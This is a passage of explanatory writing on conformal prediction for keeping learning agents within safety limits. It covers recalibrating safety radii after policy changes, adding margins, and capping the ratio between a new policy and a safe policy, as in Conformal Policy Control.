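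With a radius calibrated once and then kept, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the zone fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating with 1,000 new runs after each policy change also gave nearly zero at first, and the share recovered only once the radius had settled. This is strong evidence against relying on fresh labels alone, because even plentiful new data come from a policy the agent no longer follows.

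Their solution is to add a margin for the coming change. If a change in the radius alters the pedestrian's path by at most κ times as much, and the new data suggest a radius q smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

(q + κ × r) ÷ (1 + κ)

In a second simulation, a drone flying among five others started with a radius of 8 metres. The first calibration suggested 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the drone moved only to (1.31 + 4.8) ÷ 1.6 = 3.82 metres, and later to about 1 metre. With this rule, both simulations kept to the 90 per cent target throughout. (No method led to a collision among the drones, which had all learned to avoid one another, so a broken guarantee does not always mean an accident.)

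However, the designers need an initial safe radius and a reliable value for κ. They can find a reliable κ when small changes in the policy lead to small changes in behaviour. A deep Q-network does not guarantee this, because a tiny change in two nearly equal Q-values can switch the car from braking to accelerating. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for robot controllers. Its thresholds are valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data, unless a known bound covers the difference between the old policy and the new one.

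Some methods avoid this requirement by adjusting the threshold after each error. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one such method guarantees only the long-run average error rate. An average miss rate of 1 per cent over 10,000 dangerous actions would allow 100 misses in a row.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the policy instead of correcting the estimator. The agent can't know how the world will respond to its actions, but it can calculate how much more often a new policy would choose each action than a safe policy does. If the safe policy steers left at one spot 1 per cent of the time and the new policy would do so 20 per cent of the time, each recorded accident from steering left there counts 20 times in the new policy's estimated risk.

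Prinster and colleagues explain why this approach fails when it is used to estimate the risk of many candidate policies and pick the boldest one that looks safe. Some estimates are too low by chance, and the choice favours the policies with those estimates, much as a learning agent favours the actions its gate wrongly passes. Their method starts from the safe policy and loosens a cap on the ratio between the candidate policy's probabilities and the safe policy's. It stops before the estimated risk, with an allowance for error, exceeds the user's limit.

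They tested the method on answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work. Driving would be harder because the ratios multiply from step to step. A policy that makes each action in a sequence 1.1 times as likely makes a sequence of 50 actions 117 times as likely, so a few recorded drives would dominate the estimate. The method also assumes that the environment does not change. And because it caps the ratio, the car can never take an action that the safe policy never takes, so it would stay off the boat ramp but would also avoid a safe bridge that the old policy never crossed.
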